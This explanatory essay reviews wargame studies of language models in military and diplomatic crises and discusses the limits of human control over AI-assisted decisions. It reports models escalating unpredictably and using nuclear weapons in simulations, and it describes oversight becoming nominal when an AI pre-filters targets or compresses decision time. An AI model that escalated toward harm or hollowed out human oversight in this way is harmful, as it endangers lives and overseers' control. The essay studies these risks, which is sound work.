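In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In each game, a single model controlled eight countries that interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day it chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

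All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful behaviour, so its results are weak evidence of how the models people normally use would behave.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people, which the first experiment did not do. They gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams' responses. The people and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in some individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the scenario.

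In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a deadline.

If 20 of 21 independent games involve nuclear use, the 95% interval for the rate of nuclear use runs from about 76% to almost 100%. This range applies only to games with the same models and rules, not to the chance that an AI would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, since nobody could die. Only models played, so the result also doesn't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. All the models in these experiments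 are now out of date.

Wargames are better at showing that a failure is possible, and what can trigger it, than at showing that a model is safe. If a deadline makes a model more aggressive in a game, testers have good reason to check for the same effect before anyone relies on its advice in a real emergency. A cautious result would be weaker evidence of how the model will behave later, because the model might have recognised the game or might meet an unfamiliar situation.

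*Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026) describes a University of Florida study that gave models three tasks: flying a drone through a windy city, choosing investments and assessing patients. Models that took more risks in one task tended to take more in the others. Experts who read records of the models' decisions often misjudged how risky the models were. A commander who picks a model for its reputation for caution could therefore get a risk-taking one, which a well-designed wargame might reveal. None of the tasks was an international crisis, so whether the pattern holds in war remains untested.

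### The cost of keeping a person in charge

People make fatal mistakes under pressure too, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Sometimes they don't have time to decide. Suppose eight missiles appear 20 kilometres from a ship, all travelling at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 67 seconds. If the crew needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, it has time to approve only four. The Pentagon's directive already exempts some weapons that defend against such attacks from senior review, if people supervise them.

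A ban can also lead to deaths outside war. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. Under a rule that only people may make life-and-death decisions on the road, those crashes would have happened. People who support such a rule for weapons need to explain why it shouldn't also apply to cars. The best answer is probably that a car is meant to avoid hurting anyone, whereas a weapon's decision to attack is a decision to harm someone.

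The CSIS researchers argue that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them. They recommend experimenting in American training exercises, where mistakes would do less damage. This is a good argument for collecting evidence, but Russia's progress doesn't make autonomous weapons reliable.

How much we lose by refusing to delegate a decision to AI depends on the alternatives. An industrial plant may lose little or nothing, because conventional automatic shutdown systems already act faster than people. In a nuclear crisis, a government may be able to remove the time pressure instead of delegating the decision. If some of its missiles are on submarines that would survive an attack, its leader doesn't have to decide whether to retaliate before the first warhead lands.

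### When a person approves a machine's judgement

Even if a person makes the final decision, an AI may already have determined most of it. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 possible targets and shows a commander ten. The commander can reject any of the ten, but can't notice that the AI misidentified one of them if the only evidence is the AI's summary. The commander also can't choose any of the other 990, but a record of the decision would still show that a person approved it.

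Speed can have the same effect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened decision times so much that people need it to keep up. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing the system. Even the wider definition of an autonomous weapon proposed at CSIS wouldn't clearly cover software that recommends every target but waits for a person to press the button.

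This is a serious objection to rules that protect only the final step. Governments could require a source of information that doesn't pass through the AI, and enough time to consult it. They could also plant false AI assessments in drills and count how many the crew rejects, to test whether people use their authority.

Such drills have limits as well. Even if a crew rejects all 20 planted false warnings, its true rate of accepting them could be as high as 14%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The evidence about people in a nuclear crisis is no better, and may be worse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, but one correct decision doesn't show how often other officers would make it. A decision too rare to test an AI on is also too rare to test people on, so nobody can show that people make fewer mistakes.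 The case for keeping the decision with them then has to rest on accountability and on the time they can gain to question a warning.
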